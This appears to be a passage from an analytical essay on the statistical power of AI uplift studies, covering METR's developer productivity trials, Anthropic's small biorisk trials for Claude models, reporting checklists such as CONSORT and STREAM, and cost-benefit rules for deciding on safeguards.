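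The study also has a null result on a long virology design task, where the control arm averaged 0.58 and the treatment arm 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models added little because both arms received the key scientific paper. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did this task. With seven or eight per arm, the minimum detectable effect is roughly 1.5 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

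### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

A small trial can get more information by having each participant do many tasks, as Becker and colleagues did in their trial for METR. Its 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Between them, they listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Allowing AI increased the time taken to complete a task by 19%.

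The trial's interval implies that it could reliably detect a time saving of about 20% or more. If each developer had done only one task, with eight developers using AI and eight working without it, the same level of noise would have meant that the trial could reliably detect only savings of almost 60% or more. Having each developer do multiple tasks worked well here partly because the developers differed little from one another once the analysis accounted for their forecasts.

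The researchers had to decide whether to treat the 16 developers as a random sample of all developers. In a later version of the paper, they explain that their main interval does not do this because they did not recruit developers at random. When they repeatedly resampled the developers and then each one's tasks, the interval became somewhat wider.

Sixteen people are also too few for comparisons between types of user. The first version of the paper reported that AI saved time for the only developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial, and suggested that skilled users might benefit. A second developer then said they had understated their own experience. With that person included, the estimated speedup for experienced users fell from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

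METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more), but neither result is statistically significant.

The follow-up had more than three times as many tasks, but this did not make it more trustworthy. By then, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates and calls the data "an unreliable signal".

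The first trial had some of this selection. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Holding back a task before the coin toss does not bias the comparison among the remaining tasks, but it excludes tasks where AI might help most. Abandoning a task after the coin toss is worse, because the tasks in the two conditions may no longer be alike.

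The effect may also vary a great deal, as the formula with τ allows. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the follow-up, adjusting for differences between developers and tasks. One of its calculations gives a 20% speedup, but the author deliberately chose values that favour a high estimate, to explore what selection could have hidden.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept the condition without AI, and fixed tasks for everyone, which would stop participants from choosing their own. It is also considering assigning each developer to a single condition. This would reduce the selection of tasks, but METR expects it to discourage even more people from joining and to have less power. Surveys are cheap, and METR (2026) regards them as a useful complement to experiments, but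 people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately. After the first trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Misuse studies usually assign fixed tasks, which avoids one of these problems. Recruiting a control arm for them will still get harder as more people come to rely on AI.

### Who takes part and what it costs

A few participants can be enough to detect an effect if it is very large or if each person provides many measurements. But they still represent few kinds of user, and giving them more tasks does not change that. If one potential attacker in ten is unusually good at getting help from a chatbot, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of including no one like that, and a random sample of 16 has a 19% chance.

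Participants in real studies are less varied than a random sample would be. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most hands-on uplift studies to recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. They also argue that larger studies are more likely to capture important ways people and AI interact, but this is true only if the extra participants differ from the first ones. A team that can afford 20 more people may therefore learn more by recruiting them from a different group.

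Participants' pay is a small part of a study's cost. The developers in METR's first trial earned $150 an hour, or about $74,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 or $50 an hour, which would total about $44,000 if everyone used all the time allowed. Neither sum includes the researchers' time.

Laboratory trials cost far more. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says it also took four people more than a year. He compares its cost with that of two biology benchmarks, which he estimates at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and concludes that the main obstacle to more trials is finding skilled staff, especially people who can run operations.

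He considers it straightforward to add another model once researchers have recruited participants, because most of the costs are fixed. But adding a model reduces statistical power. Dividing 153 people among two models and a control arm leaves 51 in each arm, so the minimum detectable effect for each model rises by about 22%.

A study can get more information from the same number of participants by testing two questions at once. *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026) notes that factorial experiments, which combine every level of one factor with every level of another, make the most efficient use of data. For example, researchers could randomly give half of 80 people a chatbot and, in a separate random draw, give half of the 80 training in research skills. The tests of the chatbot and of the training would each use all 80 people. Finding out whether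 the training makes the chatbot more useful would still take a much larger sample.

High fixed costs weaken the financial case for small laboratory trials. If 70% of Active Site's costs were fixed, for instance, doubling the number of participants would have raised the total from $1.9 million to about $2.5 million and narrowed the confidence intervals by about 29%.

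## How to report a null result and decide on safeguards

Readers can judge a null result only if researchers publish the numbers behind it. Developers have a harder problem because they usually have to decide on safeguards before anyone has run a study large enough to settle the question.

### What a report should contain

Medical researchers use a checklist called CONSORT to report randomised trials. The latest version, published in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. AI developers have their own checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The table shows how far each checklist covers the basic facts about an uplift study.

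| What readers need | Why they need it | CONSORT 2025 | STREAM's main checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and teams per arm | To judge precision | Yes | No |
| Control success rate | To work out the study's power | Yes | Partly, as a human baseline |
| Interval for the uplift | To see which effects remain possible | Yes | Partly, as uncertainty in the model's score |
| Margin | To see which effects would matter | Not by name | Partly, as results that would rule a danger in or out |
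| Planned power and its assumptions | To see what the researchers expected | Yes | No |
| Number of outcomes tested | To allow for chance findings | Yes | No |
| Model version and active safeguards | To know which system the result applies to | Only as part of the treatment | Yes |

STREAM has these gaps because McCaslin and colleagues wrote its first version for benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. CONSORT has separate extensions for non-inferiority trials and for trials that randomise groups, so researchers who test against a margin or randomise teams should consult those too.

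Two more CONSORT items suit uplift studies well. For success-or-failure outcomes, Hopewell and colleagues ask researchers to report both the absolute and the relative effect. The two measures led to different conclusions in the Active Site trial. They also ask researchers to describe any other care each group received, which in an uplift study would include AI tools that control participants used against the rules.

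STREAM covers questions that rarely come up in medicine. Developers should state how long they had to interpret the results before release, what evidence would overturn their conclusion, and whether anyone involved notably disagreed with it.

A study with five people per arm could satisfy every item on both lists and still provide very little information. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade a trial's quality, and STREAM also covers only reporting. Checklists do seem to make reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. More careful journals may also be more likely to endorse CONSORT, which could explain part of the difference.

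When developers have good reasons to keep results secret, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that they give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Secrecy is a poor reason to omit the number of participants or the width of an interval, since neither would help anyone make a weapon. Success rates for each stage are more sensitive because they could show an attacker which steps are hardest.

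### Rewriting "the model provides no uplift"

Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the invented study of 40 novices writes, "The model provides no uplift." This sentence turns a null result into a finding of zero, and extends it to every user, task and version of the model. An accurate report would be longer:

> In a randomised study, 7 of 20 novices completed the task with the chatbot, and 4 of 20 did so with internet search alone. The difference was 15 percentage points (95% interval −12 to +42), and the risk ratio was 1.75 (0.6 to 5.1). Before the study, we chose 20 points as the smallest uplift that would matter, and the results do not rule out an uplift that large. The study had a 19% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. Participants worked alone. We tested one outcome, using the March version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

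A one-sentence summary of the small study could be "The study was too small to show whether the chatbot helps novices." The invented study with 5,000 people per arm would justify a much stronger sentence: "The chatbot raised novices' success rate by no more than about two percentage points." Reporting either result as "We found no evidence of uplift" would hide this difference.

### What developers disclose

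Developers publish most of their safety tests in the system cards or model reports that accompany new models. Few of these tests have involved people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) surveyed seven companies and listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It did not count OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.

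The tests that companies do publish can be hard to assess. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that methods and results were often very opaque, and that the need to keep dangerous information secret probably didn't fully explain this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with STREAM, but covered only benchmarks.

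Anthropic's smallest published trial is a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that some participants had a version of Claude, others had only the internet, and the tasks were fairly basic. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude.

The pilot was almost certain to produce a null result. If it had four people per arm, a success-or-failure outcome would be significant in Claude's favour only if all four people with Claude succeeded and all four without it failed, so a single success in the control arm guaranteed a null result for that task. Anthropic reports this well, giving the sample size and saying that the pilot "did not provide strong evidence one way or another".

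Anthropic also took the high success rate as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. Eight participants provide more evidence about this than about uplift, because estimating a success rate requires no comparison between arms. If all eight succeeded at a task, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 63% to 100%. But this evidence applies only to basic tasks and to people like the participants. In the Active Site trial, whose tasks were much harder, five of 76 people without chatbots completed all three core tasks.

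### A ratio of 2.53

The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains the best-documented link between a small trial and a decision on safeguards. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and each of the others also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

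The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. From these scores, Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

The passage on the trial does not define "±", and the intervals depend heavily on what it means. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the ratios under three readings. The first assumes nine people per group.

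| If "±" is | Opus 4 (2.53) | Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| The standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's estimated uplift of 2.53 is below 2.8, but the interval includes 2.8 under all three readings of "±", so Anthropic had good reason to say that the result was too close to rule out danger. For Sonnet 4, the data exclude 2.8 by a clear margin only if "±" is the standard deviation.

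The trial could not have reached the fivefold threshold. Since the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only four. Anthropic offered "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative, but if that means a gap of 80 percentage points, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible gap was 75. When a score has a maximum, a ratio is a poor threshold unless researchers already know roughly how well the control group will do.

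Opus 4 needed Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. The trial was one of several reasons for applying the protections. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process. The model also scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger. Anthropic wrote in its report on the new protections that it could not rule out the need for them and was applying them as a precaution.

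Sonnet 4 kept the lower level of protection. The ratio of 1.70 is weaker evidence for that decision than it appears, because the trial used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic disclosed this and planned more testing, though it did not expect the results to change its decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran two more small trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose system card appeared in April 2026. Participants in both were biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise.

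In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview group's protocols as "significantly better" than those of the six people who had only the internet, but reports no test, p-value or interval in its discussion of the result. With groups of 12 and six, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. A significant result from a trial this small probably overstates how much the model helped.

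People using Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than those using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had the same 16 hours, but spread over four days instead of three. The schedule or chance could explain the gap. If individual counts had a standard deviation of two failures, a gap of one between the averages of two groups of ten would have a p-value of about 0.28.

Anthropic's benchmark for notable performance was an average below 1.8 critical failures in the group with the model. This measures how well people do with the model, rather than how much it helps them. It is easier to test than uplift with 12 people. The result was clear because even the best protocol had two critical failures. But a model could greatly improve people's plans without meeting the benchmark.

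In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The card mentions no control group. Anthropic would have considered a single plan notable if graders judged it both credible and substantially improved by the model, but no participant produced one. If one in 20 such biologists could produce such a plan with the model's help, a group of ten would include none of them 60% of the time.

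The card's conclusions are more cautious than "no uplift". Anthropic judged that the model's help with new weapons did not cross its higher threshold, but acknowledged that its overall assessment "involves judgment calls". On known weapons, Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way and applied strong safeguards. It based these judgements on expert testers and automated tests as well as the small trials.

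Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. By that standard, a trial whose control group uses today's internet, which includes AI-written material, would understate uplift.

### Comparing harm with cost

When a study leaves the question open, the developer still has to choose. A simple rule is to apply safeguards if

P × H > C

where P is the probability that the model gives material uplift, H is the harm the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is what the safeguards cost. The cost includes legitimate questions that they block. Safeguards are worth applying when P is above C/H, the break-even probability.

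If the harm is 20 times the cost, the break-even probability is 5%. Someone who starts with a 50% probability of uplift would need a null result to reduce the odds from 1:1 to less than 1:19. By the likelihood-ratio formula, a single study with a 5% significance level achieves that only if its power is above 95%. The table gives the power needed for other costs and starting beliefs at the same significance level.

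| Harm divided by cost | Break-even probability | Power needed from a 50% belief | From a 20% belief | From a 10% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 58% | already there |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 92% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 96% | 91% |

A study needs about 134 people per arm to have 95% power to detect a doubling from 20% to 40%. The null result from 20 people per arm would lower a 50% belief in such a doubling only to 45%. That changes the decision only if the harm is between about 2.0 and 2.2 times the cost of safeguards. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the developer should apply safeguards before the study and keep them after it.

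Even a very large study with a null result may not justify going without safeguards. If a 30% chance of a hidden flaw in the study keeps the estimated probability of uplift at 23% or above, safeguards remain worthwhile whenever the harm they would prevent is more than about 4.3 times their cost.

The rule is simplified because it treats uplift as either present or absent. A null result from a small study can rule out very large effects, which matters if larger effects do more harm. Before the invented study, the reader who gave equal probability to no effect and to 1.5-fold, twofold, threefold and fourfold increases expected the chatbot to raise the success rate by 130% on average. After the null result, that reader should expect a rise of 67%. If harm is proportional to the number of extra successes, the null result has roughly halved the expected harm. That could change a close decision,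 but it would not justify saying that the chatbot is harmless.

H also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they stop only half the attacks they are meant to stop, H halves, and the break-even probability in the main example rises from 5% to 10%.

### Who should have to prove what?

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's 2025 policy required the stronger protections if a model reached the danger threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. The policy also allowed Anthropic to apply more protection than it was sure a model needed.

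This approach makes sense because a company can later remove safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it cannot undo an attack. Anthropic also wanted to test and improve its protections before it was sure it needed them. Requiring a developer to rule out material uplift gives it a reason to pay for a large study, whereas it would benefit from running a small one if a null result were enough to avoid safeguards.

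The main objection to a precautionary rule is that it will lead to safeguards whether or not there is uplift, because small studies can almost never rule uplift out. If the chatbot in the invented study had no effect, a study with 20 people per arm would rule out an uplift of 20 percentage points only about half the time, and an uplift of 10 points about one time in five.

Anthropic's experience supports the objection. In 2025, the company said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Nearly a year later, it still could not say with confidence whether Mythos Preview had crossed a very similar threshold. In an account of its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which models pass most of the quick tests but the tests are not enough to show that risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory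 trial to learn more, but says the results were ambiguous and that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

Much of the burden of safeguards falls on scientists with legitimate questions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards may sometimes block harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of a later system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggers a switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model. We can't tell from one commentator's impression how often this happens to working biologists, but developers could help by publishing the rate at which they block legitimate requests.

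The objection is strongest against a rule that requires safeguards whenever uplift remains possible, because such a rule ignores cost. Comparing P × H with C does not always favour safeguards. For example, if a developer puts the probability of uplift at 45% and the harm at 1.5 times the cost, P × H is less than C and safeguards are not worth applying. When studies are small, the decision depends mostly on the starting probability and the estimates of harm and cost. A developer should publish those figures, or at least a range for them, instead of presenting the trial as the reason for its decision.

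Developers can also reduce C, the burden of safeguards, without determining how much a model helps. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers on Mythos Preview. If vetted scientists can get an exemption quickly, C falls and safeguards become easier to justify even at a low probability of uplift.

Precaution may also fail to persuade other companies. Anthropic says that uncertainty was enough for it to protect its own models but made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. An attacker could use a competitor's model instead, and one company's safeguards would then prevent less harm than its estimate of H implies.

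### Large trials twice a year

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes large randomised trials perhaps twice a year, and more often over time, as an alternative to permanent precaution or reliance on small studies. They would run alongside the benchmarks that companies run for every release, and would show whether benchmark scores are a good guide to what people can do. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or national AI safety institutes could run them.

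Righetti thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. The classifiers that block dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a worrying result would have to delay its next release or release it without them. Using classifiers early would also give developers time to make them block fewer harmless questions. He wants companies to think in advance about which trial results would make safeguards necessary.

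Between trials, he would accept somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten a model's safeguards later. He does not extend this to cases where the stakes are intolerably high, to long gaps between trials, or to releases that a company cannot reverse. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall downloaded copies.

A numerical example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose safeguards impose a burden of one unit every six months, while going without them causes 20 units of harm in the same period if the uplift is real. The model will be in use for three years, and a trial will show in six months whether the uplift is real. The developer puts the probability that it is at 4%.

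The same 4% belief supports different decisions depending on whether the developer can add safeguards later. If it can, going without them until the trial finishes has an expected cost of 0.8 units, slightly less than the one unit that safeguards would cost. If the release is irreversible, going without them has an expected cost of 4.8 units over three years, compared with a total of about 1.2 units for keeping them until the trial finishes, and afterwards only if it finds uplift.

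In practice, two trials in a row with the Active Site trial's power would have about a 50% chance of both missing a doubling, and the company might spend a year believing that the interim risk was low. Righetti's plan needs regular trials that are also larger or use tasks that more people can complete.

### Which disagreements more evidence can settle

People may disagree about safeguards because they disagree about facts, such as how much a model helps novices, how often classifiers stop an attacker, how many legitimate questions classifiers block, and whether a company could tighten safeguards quickly enough after a bad result. Larger trials and better records would bring their estimates closer together.

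Other disagreements are about how the harm compares with the burden of safeguards. Two people might agree that there is a 10% chance of material uplift and still reach opposite decisions, because one thinks the harm would be 20 times as great as the burden and the other thinks it would be five times as great. The first would adopt safeguards at any probability above 5%, and the second only above 20%. Part of that gap may be factual, such as a disagreement about how many people an attack would be likely to kill. But they may also disagree about how much delay to useful research is acceptable for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, which no uplift study can measure.

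Choosing a margin involves the same kind of judgement, as does Righetti's willingness to accept higher risk between trials. The people making these choices do not bear all the consequences. A developer loses customers if its safeguards are too strict, but most of the harm from an attack would fall on people who never used the model.
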